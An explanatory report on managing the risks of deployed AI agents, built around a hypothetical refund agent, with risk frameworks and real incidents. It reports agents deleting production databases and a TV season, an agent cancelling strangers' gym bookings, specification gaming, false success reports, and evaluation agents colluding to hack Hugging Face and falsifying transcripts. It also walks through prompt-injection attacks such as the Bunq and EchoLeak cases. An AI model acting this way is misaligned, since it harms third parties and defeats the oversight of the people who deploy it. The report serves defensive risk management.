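# Managing the risks of AI agents: how the organisations that deploy them measure risk, reduce it and set shared standards

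## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to manage its risk?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on other systems. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, while an agent can send the email, change the record, run the code or make the payment itself. Managing an agent's risk means working out what harm those actions could do and how likely it is, deciding how much of that risk is acceptable, and limiting and monitoring the agent accordingly. Much of this work falls to the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own work or service, whether it built the agent or bought it.

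There is no agreement on exactly which systems count as AI agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents. The framework lists common features instead of giving a definition: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Mohanty (2026) gives no definition in *Governing AI Agents*, arguing that the systems change too quickly for one to last. Some official texts use "agentic AI" only for a coordinator that directs several agents. This distinction matters little to deployers, because even a single agent with a payment tool can lose them money.

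### How an agent works

Consider a hypothetical retailer, with figures invented for illustration. Its agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month, can pay up to $2,000 on each, and has access to customer records and to the mailbox that customers write to. A customer emails that a $60 kettle arrived broken. The agent then works in a loop:

1. Software around the model assembles a text containing the retailer's instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's email.
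2. The model processes that text and produces a request to use a tool, in this case to look up the order.
3. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the text.
4. The model processes the longer text, which now shows that the kettle cost $60 and arrived nine days ago, and produces a request to pay $60.
5. The software makes the payment and adds the confirmation. The model drafts an email to the customer, the software sends it, and the loop ends.

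An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of steps it takes on one task, covering what it read, planned, called and changed. The model produces text that names a tool and the inputs for it, and ordinary software carries out the call, so the model never touches the payment system directly. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) places most live checks between the request and the action, because software can still stop the action there before it has any outside effect.

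Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that this loop, not the strength of the model, makes a system an agent. A state-of-the-art model that only writes text has no agency in their sense, while an older, smaller model in a loop with write access to a database has a good deal. They therefore object to official texts that treat autonomy as a matter of degree. IMDA treats it that way, and separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how far it can decide the steps for itself). The two views are easier to reconcile than Osmond and Jego suggest. A system either runs in a loop or doesn't, but the retailer still has to choose whether a clerk confirms every payment, some payments or none.

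By late 2026 agents can sustain long pieces of work, at least in software and research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that an agent completes half the time. In May 2026 METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In September OpenAI announced a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) put the output of the company's agents at more than three days of research for every human workday.

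Such results are little guide to how an agent would handle a refund queue. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Refund requests can be messy because customers are often confused and occasionally dishonest. There is also less experience of using agents outside software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how customers used the company's Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026, and found that software engineering made up nearly half of all tool use and customer service no more than a few percent.

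### Who can see and change what

Several organisations stand between the model and the person asking for a refund, and each sees only part of what happens. The developer trains the underlying model or builds the agent product. The platform provider supplies the infrastructure on which agents run and sets the rules for using it. *DelegateEval* (2026) describes this role for platforms where individuals publish their own agents. The deployer here is the retailer. The user is the person who makes requests to the agent, in this case the customer.

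| Role | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests that reach the model, and the model's outputs | Training, built-in refusals, documentation |
| Platform provider | Activity that passes through its service | Platform rules, available tools, logging and access features |
| Deployer | Whole trajectories, if it records them or its supplier exposes them; its own data; what happened afterwards | The task, instructions, permissions, spending limits and approvals |
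| User | Their own messages and the result | What they ask for and what they disclose |

A model's developer sees only part of what its customers' agents do. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (individual requests by an agent to use a tool) from its customers' traffic, but it could not reliably link them into sessions. It also could not tell whether the financial trades among them went through, or whether a person later reviewed the results. It could follow work from start to finish only in Claude Code, its own coding agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of how to trace agents to their owners, assumes that, for agents in general, the vendor hosts and logs the model, while the operator runs the tools and surrounding software on its own machines, where the vendor cannot see them.

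Deployers also have incomplete knowledge of the systems they use. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the European Union's AI Act, companies that build on someone else's model depend on the developer's assurances about its behaviour and limits. Some faults, such as a tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, are also easier to fix in the model than in each product built on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs. It concludes that no single party controls the supply chain and none should carry the whole regulatory burden.

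*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined the terms of service of coding agents and found that they treat whatever the agent does as the customer's own use, no matter how much it did unprompted. IMDA also holds that deployers remain accountable for their agents' actions, while Mohanty finds no settled framework for dividing liability among the parties involved. CIPL's *Agentic AI* (2025) proposes shared responsibility, with developers answering for design and testing and deployers for configuration and use. CIPL is a think tank inside a law firm, funded partly by more than 85 member companies, and it thanks two sellers of agents, Salesforce and Workday, for contributing to the report. Giving deployers a long list of duties suits companies that sell agents, but the proposed division does match what each side can observe.

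One organisation can also be both developer and deployer, as when a retailer downloads an open model, writes its own loop and connects the result to a live database.

Whatever the contract terms, the deployer has to make some decisions because nobody else is in a position to make them. One is whether to use an agent at all. IMDA warns that fixed rules suit some processes better, and a simple rule may be enough to handle a refund for an item that the warehouse has already scanned back in. If the retailer does use an agent, the retailer, not the model developer, chooses its permissions, such as the $2,000 limit and access to the mailbox. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level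 of risk" it can introduce.

The retailer makes a similar choice about data. It could let the agent open every customer's record, or only the record of the customer who wrote in. This choice also affects people who never contacted the agent, because a careless lookup can expose their records. Only the retailer is in a position to know who its customers are, what refunds the law entitles them to, and how a wrong refusal would harm them.

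### Likelihood, severity and what remains

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. IMDA lists factors in an agent's design that affect each. Autonomy, complex tasks and exposure to untrusted outside material raise the likelihood. Access to sensitive data, permission to change records as well as read them, and actions that are hard to reverse raise the severity.

Here are two ways the refund agent could lose money, again with invented numbers. In ordinary work, it makes a wrong payment on one request in 200, and the average mistake costs $80. At 10,000 requests a month, that makes 50 mistakes, which cost $4,000. There is also a 2% chance each month that a fraudster finds a wording that gets the agent to pay the full $2,000, and collects 300 times before anyone notices. That would cost $600,000, so the expected cost is 2% of that, or $12,000 a month.

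The combined expected loss is $16,000 a month. The retailer can budget for the $4,000 of routine mistakes, but the fraud might cost nothing for four years and then $600,000 in a few days. The total doesn't show this difference, so risk managers consider likelihood and severity separately as well as multiplying them.

A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that reduces the chance or size of a harm. Many frameworks call it a "control". Suppose the retailer lets the agent issue refunds of up to $200 on its own and sends larger ones to a clerk. The same fraud would then cost $60,000 if it happened, which is an expected loss of $1,200 a month. If routine mistakes still cost $4,000 a month, the total expected loss falls to $5,200 a month. This is the residual risk, meaning what remains with the safeguards in place. The cap makes the fraud smaller but no less likely, and the retailer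 also has to pay for the clerk's time.

Whether $5,200 is acceptable depends on the retailer's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it will accept in return for the benefit. If its managers accept average losses of up to $6,000 a month and no single loss above $100,000, the agent is acceptable only with the cap. This calculation is weak because no retailer could know the 2% with much confidence. It also leaves out harms that are hard to express in dollars, such as a leaked home address.

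Public bodies also differ in how much risk they accept. IMDA accepts that some risk always remains and lets each organisation judge whether it is tolerable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays out money and reads personal records would probably fall outside that advice, even if its payments were capped.

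Organisations usually identify, assess, treat, monitor and review these risks in a repeating cycle. The retailer lists what could go wrong, including what a fraudster might try, and estimates how likely and how severe each risk is. It then adds a safeguard, drops the task or accepts the loss. Once the agent is live, staff monitor what it does. They also review whether the earlier judgements still hold, both at intervals and after a change to the model or its tools. This review is easy to skip. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical scenarios, an organisation checks a procurement agent's broad permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who breaks into a minor connected tool gains the procurement agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments.

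### Why the sequence matters

Koch points out that every step an agent takes can look harmless while the sequence as a whole is unacceptable. A deployer therefore can't judge an agent's work by reading each step on its own, the way they can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it.

Suppose a stranger writes to the refund agent from a new email address, gives a real customer's name, says she has lost her old mailbox, and asks what happened to her laptop order. The agent finds the order and replies with its number and delivery date. The stranger writes back that the laptop never came, and quotes the number. The agent matches it to the record and sends $1,400 in store credit to the new address. A reviewer who saw any one of these steps alone would have approved it, because looking up an order, answering a question about it, checking a number and paying a valid claim are all normal customer service.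 But the order number didn't prove that the stranger was the customer, since the agent had given it to her.

Limits on single actions have the same gap. Koch gives the example of a procurement agent that needs human approval for purchases above €5,000. Software can apply that rule reliably, but two €3,000 orders to the same supplier would pass unless the check also keeps a running total. Koch therefore proposes judging a safeguard partly by whether it can take earlier steps into account. For the retailer, that means limits per customer and per day as well as per payment.

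Counting single actions can also make an agent look safer than it is. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and the sample over-represents jobs with many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file. Suppose the refund agent makes eight calls on each successful request (another invented figure), and the last two are a payment and an email. Three quarters of its calls would be harmless lookups and checks, yet every successful request would end in actions the retailer cannot easily reverse. A mistake in an early lookup could also make the payment wrong.

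A trajectory can run across more than one system. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component connected to an agent that sorts customer support tickets. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked once at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In such a case, the retailer's refund agent could work as designed and still pay out on a false instruction from another agent.

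## What can go wrong when an organisation deploys an agent?

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sorts the security risks of agents into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, including the US cyber security agency CISA (2026), released the guidance on 1 May 2026. The categories overlap, and one incident often involves several, so they work better as a checklist before launch than as a way to classify incidents afterwards. The guidance focuses on cyber security and only briefly mentions other harms, such as treating some customers less fairly than others.

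### Privilege risks

Privilege risks come from the access an agent holds. The agencies give everyday examples of excessive access, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings or an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The retailer would make the same mistake if it let the refund agent edit customer records that it only needs to read.

Outsiders can also exploit access that the agent needs for its task. For example, a customer with no access to a retailer's payment system can write to an agent that has it and try to get it to pay her. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program with many rights to act for them. Any payment then appears in the logs as the agent's ordinary work, which delays detection. A thief who steals the agent's credentials, the keys or tokens that prove its identity to other systems,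 also takes longer to detect for this reason.

Access to a mailbox carries this risk too. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire tested customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in rewards for reporting flaws. Many chatbots can email the customer a copy of the conversation. Some didn't properly check who was asking, so De Ceukelaire could get them to send what amounted to phishing emails to other people from the company's own address. The refund agent also writes from a company address, which customers have good reason to trust.

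In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of a startup called PocketOS, with no outsider involved. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent came from the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus model. It was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code, which it used to delete the database and its backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, also puts the time at nine seconds, too short for anyone to step in. By giving the agent access to its code, PocketOS had in practice also given it access to whatever the key opened. Two ordinary safeguards were missing: keeping powerful keys out of files the agent can read, and keeping backups out of its reach.

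### Design and configuration risks

The agencies' second category covers insecure choices in how an organisation builds and sets up the system. Examples are outside components with privileges nobody reviewed, weak separation between agents, out-of-date lists of what an agent may use, and permission checks that run only once. Suppose the retailer verifies a customer's identity only when a conversation opens. Ten minutes later the customer asks about an order in someone else's name, and the agent still treats her as verified.

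Meta's AI support assistant for Instagram is the closest documented parallel to the refund agent. It could link a new email address to an account and start a password reset. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video posted by hackers in which someone asked the assistant to add a new address to an account, and the assistant sent a reset code to that address. Hackers briefly defaced the Obama White House account, among others. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) dates the problem from 17 April to 31 May 2026, and the Office of the Maine Attorney General lists 20,225 people as affected.

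Meta's system failed to check that the email address belonged to the account holder. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20000 accounts* reports that the tool sent reset links to arbitrary, unverified addresses. According to CyberInsider's *Meta notifies 20000 Instagram users whose accounts were hijacked*, Meta says the recovery tool worked as intended and the bug lay in a separate piece of code. If so, a better model would not have helped, because the fault was in the ordinary software that should have checked the request. The hackers said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The retailer could likewise have its payment software refuse any refund that doesn't go to the original payment card, whatever the agent requests.

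### Behaviour risks: prompt injection

Behaviour risks are the ways an agent may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable. Outsiders can create these risks through prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows their instructions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a direct form, where the attacker is the user, from an indirect form, where the attacker controls something else the agent reads. The refund agent is open to both because it takes messages from strangers and reads attachments and order notes.

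The attack works because of how agents receive information. Conventional software keeps data strictly apart from commands, as Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, explains, but an agent receives both as ordinary language. The retailer's instructions and the customer's email reach the model as parts of one text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which sentences have authority. An indirect attack on the refund agent would go like this:

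1. An outsider writes an instruction into a document and attaches it to a refund request.
2. The agent starts work on the request, and one of its tools opens the document.
3. The software adds the document's contents to the text that the model processes.
4. The model follows the planted instruction and produces a request to use a tool, for example to email another customer's address to the outsider.
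5. The software carries out the request, because the agent has permission to send emails.

The harm happens at the fifth step, so the same planted text would do little damage if the agent could only look up the order in question.

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, demonstrated such an attack on a bank's assistant. They work for Blue41, a company that sells security for agents, and found the flaw in testing, before any known theft. The attacker sends a customer €0.02 and puts the planted text in the transfer's description. When the customer later asks the assistant to show recent transactions, the assistant reads the description and delivers a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app. The attack required no carelessness from the customer, because the bank had let the model receive text from strangers as if it were the bank's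 own data.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that became public in mid-2025, could have leaked confidential data in a similar way. Chhabra and colleagues explain that an email with planted text could make Copilot send out the data without the user doing anything. Copilot could read emails from outsiders, had access to confidential material and had a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the leak, but an assistant without the first two is much less useful in an office.

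Developers have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Some companies admit they may never solve it, according to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*. Deployers therefore have to plan for some attacks succeeding.

### Behaviour risks without an attacker

An agent can also meet the wording of its goal while defeating the goal's purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. If the retailer told its refund agent to minimise complaints, the agent could comply by paying everyone who complained.

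Overreach is a related failure, in which the agent takes a step nobody asked for. In August 2026 Australia's ABC News reported the case of Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent to look for a better slot. According to Cyber Daily, the agent found it could cancel other people's reservations, tried this on the person at the top of the list, and moved Andrew up to third. Andrew asked it to reverse the change, but it couldn't. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case the next day as an example of specification gaming.

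The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* traces the incident to a vulnerability in the gym's booking software, which checked who could book a class or join a waitlist but not who could remove someone from one. Both explanations are right, since the agent did more than it was asked and the software let it. Organisations that have no agents of their own are also at risk. A retailer's customers may soon send agents to claim their refunds, and those agents will try whatever the retailer's website allows.

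Some of the most damaging cases involve deletion. In October 2026 an agent with access to a production server deleted the finished season of a Swedish competition show, weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* attributes the account to sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet. The raw footage survived, but the backup system had failed, so the makers had to edit the whole season again. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. That reasonably describes giving an agent the power to delete months of work without a working backup, but it doesn't explain why the agent deleted the season.

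The coding company Replit had a similar failure in 2025. According to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent evidently could still delete the data during the freeze, and withdrawing its permission for that period would have prevented this.

False reports of success are harder to notice than deletions. If the payment system times out but the refund agent tells the customer that the money is on its way, the request counts as resolved until the customer complains. Such errors can happen without any intent to deceive. The agencies note that developers typically train models to produce answers people rate highly, rather than to recognise the limits of their knowledge. They add that some AI systems have strategically hidden their actions or capabilities. Either way,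 the retailer should count refunds from the payment system's records, not the agent's messages.

### Structural risks

Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. One agent's error can become another's input. Suppose the refund agent misreads a photo of a broken kettle and records a dangerous electrical fault. A stock agent reads the note and withdraws the kettle from sale, so a purchasing agent cancels the next delivery. A manager who checks finds three consistent records, all based on one misread photo. If such errors were as common as the wrong payments in the earlier invented example, the refund agent would leave 50 false notes a month for other agents to act on.

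The agencies describe a worse version, in which a small coordination flaw makes agents keep replanning and passing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some steps fail, and agents fill the gaps with invented results that others accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious outside tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system. Tool choice is a weak point even in normal conditions, because agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and attackers can publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

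Agents can also cooperate when nobody intends them to. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in a cyber security evaluation OpenAI was running on its own agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluation was scored. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation, but as PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) observed when California sued OpenAI, the hacked company pays for the clean-up in such cases.

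### Accountability risks

Accountability risks arise when no one can establish why an agent did something or who is responsible. If one agent plans a refund, another retrieves the order and a third makes the payment, any of them may have caused a wrong payment, or the error may have occurred in a handover between them. Rerunning the case may not help, because an agent can act differently on the same request. Logs are often long, repetitive and split between systems. If each request took eight tool calls, as assumed earlier, the retailer would have 80,000 calls a month to search.

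Even a complete log may not show why an agent made a decision. Suppose the agent refuses a refund because the customer missed a 14-day deadline. The deadline may have come from the retailer's policy, or from the model's training data, where such deadlines are common. The agencies warn that agents with access to the right documents may still rely on the model's internal knowledge, often with no sign of this in the output. The retailer then couldn't explain the refusal to the customer or know how many others had received the same wrong answer.

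Logs can also be false. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The figure is approximate because METR had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### How OWASP's list compares

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), part of a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a top ten of risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The list covers specific attacks and failures, while the agencies' categories describe broad sources of risk. Prompt injection falls under Agent Goal Hijack, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decisions. The kettle example falls under Cascading Failures. Other entries span several of the agencies' categories.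 Tool Misuse and Exploitation, for example, can result from an ambiguous prompt, excessive privileges or poisoned input.

The lists also differ in coverage. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, gives the titles of all ten OWASP entries, and none is about logs or tracing responsibility. A retailer that worked only from OWASP's list could easily neglect its records. But OWASP has an entry for Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, which would cover a clerk who approves a fraudulent refund because the agent's explanation sounds convincing, and the agencies have no separate category for that. Official terminology is still changing. The US standards agency NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December.

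### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports establish that a kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. To turn that into a rate, Cyera would need to know how many agents were in use, and no such count exists. Among 10,000 agents, 188 failures would be nearly 2%. Among 10 million, they would be about one in 53,000. (Both totals are invented.)

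TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported an agent-related incident in the previous 12 months. This is a share of companies, so it doesn't show how often agents fail, and a company with one minor mishap counts as much as one that lost a database. The survey also found that 82% of enterprises had agents in their systems that they hadn't known about, so most respondents could not have counted their own agents accurately. Token Security, which sells security products, commissioned the survey.

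Most failures probably never become public. Nobody appears to have told the person whom Andrew's agent removed from the waiting list, and the booking software's maker told ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters. Some errors also go unreported because the people affected have little reason to mention them, such as a customer who receives $80 too much, while a missing database is noticed within minutes. Reporting is patchy even at AI companies. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, METR documented dozens of incidents across the major developers and has called for these companies to log such events systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

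The known cases also don't reliably show which safeguards matter most. Meta and TV4 both had reason to play down the agent's role, while security vendors, who supply much of the other evidence, benefit from emphasising it. Nobody reports on the companies whose agents could also reach the backups but never deleted anything, so the reported deletions can't show how much a separate backup lowers the risk.

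## What do general risk-management frameworks offer for autonomous systems?

Published incidents are a poor guide to which safeguards matter most, but general risk-management frameworks can help a deployer decide what to check, who checks it and when. A retailer is most likely to encounter the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Banks have their own tradition of checking statistical models, and security teams often work from NIST's catalogue of security controls. All of these help an organisation keep track of its agents and make named people responsible for them. They offer much less guidance on what should happen between an agent's request to make a payment and the payment itself.

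### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released the framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 for voluntary use. *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and breaks these into 72 short statements of what an organisation should have in place. Organisations can choose the statements that suit them instead of treating the list as a checklist. They can take the functions in any order once governance is in place, though NIST expects most to start with Map. The refund agent could go through all four functions as follows, with invented figures that build on the earlier ones.

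Govern covers the policies and responsibilities that everything else depends on. Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, staff receive training, and someone keeps an inventory of AI systems and plans how to retire them safely. The retailer, for example, adds the agent to its inventory and records its owner (the head of customer service), its supplier and model, and who may raise the refund cap. It also schedules a review every three months.

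Map establishes what the system is for, whom it affects, which laws apply, and how likely and how large each effect is. NIST suggests using public incident reports as evidence, so the retailer should include the Instagram breach. The output is a list of possible harms, each with an estimate of its likelihood and size. The list would include the routine mistakes and fraud costed earlier, as well as leaked home addresses and refusals of valid claims. By the end of Map, the retailer should know enough to make a first decision on whether to use the agent.

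Measure means testing the system before launch and regularly afterwards, in conditions close to real use, and reporting the results. Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 past requests through the agent with payments switched off and finds seven wrong payments, a rate of 0.7% instead of the assumed 0.5%. At 10,000 requests a month, 70 mistakes would cost $5,600. Adding the $1,200 expected from fraud under the $200 cap brings the total to $6,800, which is more than the $6,000 that managers accept. The report should also state its uncertainty, since seven errors in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 1.4%. NIST also wants organisations to record the risks they can't measure, which here include the 2% monthly chance of fraud.

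Under Manage, the retailer acts on these results. It can reduce a risk, transfer it (for example, to an insurer), avoid it by dropping the task, or accept it. Suppose four of the seven mistakes involved orders with several items. The retailer writes a treatment plan that sends such orders to a clerk and names the people who can switch the agent off. If the clerk gets these orders right, about 30 mistakes a month remain, and the expected loss falls to $3,600.

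NIST is revising the framework. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would not change how well the framework suits agents.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI and keep improving that governance. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, but not against the AI RMF. RockCyber, a security consultancy, suggests starting with the AI RMF and adding ISO/IEC 42001 later if the organisation needs a certificate, because much of the work can be reused.

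Two related standards give guidance on parts of this work. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) covers managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) covers assessing an AI system's impact on people and society. A risk assessment of the refund agent could easily concentrate on the retailer's own losses, while an impact assessment has to consider the customer who can't afford a new cooker until the refund for the broken one arrives.

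A 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found that the organisation's management system met the standard's requirements. If the retailer's supplier has one, it probably has named owners for its products, and carries out and reviews risk assessments. This is useful to know because the supplier will have to respond when someone reports a flaw.

The certificate doesn't show how often the agent makes a wrong payment, whether it resists prompt injection, or whether its spending limit works. Two suppliers could both hold certificates even if one supplier's agent made ten times as many mistakes as the other's. Koch concludes that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent has no meaningful controls when it acts. Koch read only public summaries of the ISO standards, so the paper can't establish exactly what their clauses omit. But the conclusion doesn't depend on those details,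 because certification to a management system standard covers how an organisation works, not how its product behaves.

Buyers should also read the certificate's scope, which may not include the team that builds the agent. Even a broad scope wouldn't cover the retailer's own choices, such as letting the agent read the whole customer database. Some newer schemes, such as the agent standard AIUC-1, add tests of the product itself.

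### Model risk management in banks

Banks have long relied on models that may be wrong. In banking, a "model" is usually a statistical method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. According to *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, before 2011 a bank might have had only a few people approving models, and traders often controlled the models they used. Those traders could choose assumptions that made their own results look better.

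In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Banks had to keep an inventory of their models and separate the people who validated a model from those who built or used it. The guidance relied on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. This depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. At the retailer, a reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the refund agent has the wrong incentives, and a junior analyst who finds a serious flaw may not have the influence to delay the launch.

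The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also defines a model more narrowly, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic. Under SR 11-7, some dealers thought that even a spreadsheet for rating customers might count as a model. Supervisors will not criticise banks merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

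A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must rely on their wider risk management to choose controls for these systems. If a bank used an agent to handle refunds, the guidance would cover a conventional model that scored each claim for fraud, but not the agent that read the score and paid the refund.

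The methods are still useful to anyone who deploys an agent. SR 26-2 describes outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. The retailer could compare the refunds its agent approved with the goods that came back to the warehouse. The agencies also expect banks to validate products bought from vendors, even when the vendor won't disclose the code or data. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is finished, it should consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. A retailer in a hurry to launch before Christmas could likewise start with a $50 cap.

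SR 26-2 also asks banks to consider the combined risk of models that depend on one another or share assumptions. This applies well to agents. If the retailer's refund, stock and purchasing agents all run on the same underlying model, one weakness could affect all three at once, and reviewers assessing each agent separately might treat it as a minor problem.

Regulators have begun to fill the gap that the footnote left. In April the agencies were planning to ask for public comments on generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG (2026). The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, then introduced a framework for bank examiners, intended mainly for generative and agentic systems. (US agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", following an executive order in September.) The framework's main principle is that controls should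 become stricter as the possible consequences grow, whatever the technology. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC's framework deals with agents' actions more directly than SR 26-2 does. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may document which systems an agent can access, what actions it can take, who can invoke it and when a person should review or suspend it. The framework also covers outside agents that reach a bank through its customer channels, much as Andrew's agent reached the gym. But it creates no new requirements. The law firm's summary repeatedly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, so the framework is more useful for anticipating an examiner's likely questions than for working out the minimum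 a bank must do.

### What NIST's security documents add

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies borrow from. It already includes least privilege, the principle of giving a person or program only the access its task needs. It is difficult to choose among the controls and work out what each one means for a particular system, and an overlay does this in advance. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, with supplementary guidance, that adapt the catalogue's standard selections. An overlay for agents might specify that a refund agent's payment credential should work only for refunds and expire when the request is closed.

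NIST has not yet published a control overlay for AI agents. In August 2025 it proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. DHInsights gives office assistants and coding assistants as examples of single agents, and says the multi-agent overlay covers agents that coordinate on complex workflows. By 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed the project, the page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still had no draft of either agent overlay. The most advanced document was an annotated outline, released in January, of the overlay for predictive AI, which produces scores and forecasts. A supplier that advertises compliance with NIST's agent overlays is therefore claiming to comply with documents that NIST hasn't published.

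NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which extends its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In February 2026, KPMG described it as a voluntary preliminary draft that NIST envisages organisations using alongside the AI RMF. Organisations would need both because the planned overlays protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and an agent can harm a customer without a security failure. For example, the refund agent could misunderstand the returns policy and reject a valid claim while using only the access it was supposed to have.

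### Do these frameworks fail for agents?

Much of the content of general risk-management frameworks carries over easily to systems that act on their own, though critics often argue that the frameworks can't deal with them. An inventory helps with unknown agents, which most enterprises in the Cloud Security Alliance survey had found. Ownership gives someone the authority to stop an agent, documentation lets a new manager see why the cap is $200, and review catches changes after launch. The AI RMF also includes regular monitoring of recovery plans, which might have revealed the Swedish television producers' failed backup in time.

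The inventory needs more detail for agents than for conventional models. If an entry lists only the model and its version, it will stay the same when someone connects the agent to the mailbox, even though the risk changes greatly. The retailer should therefore also record the agent's tools, permissions and credentials, and any change to them should prompt a review.

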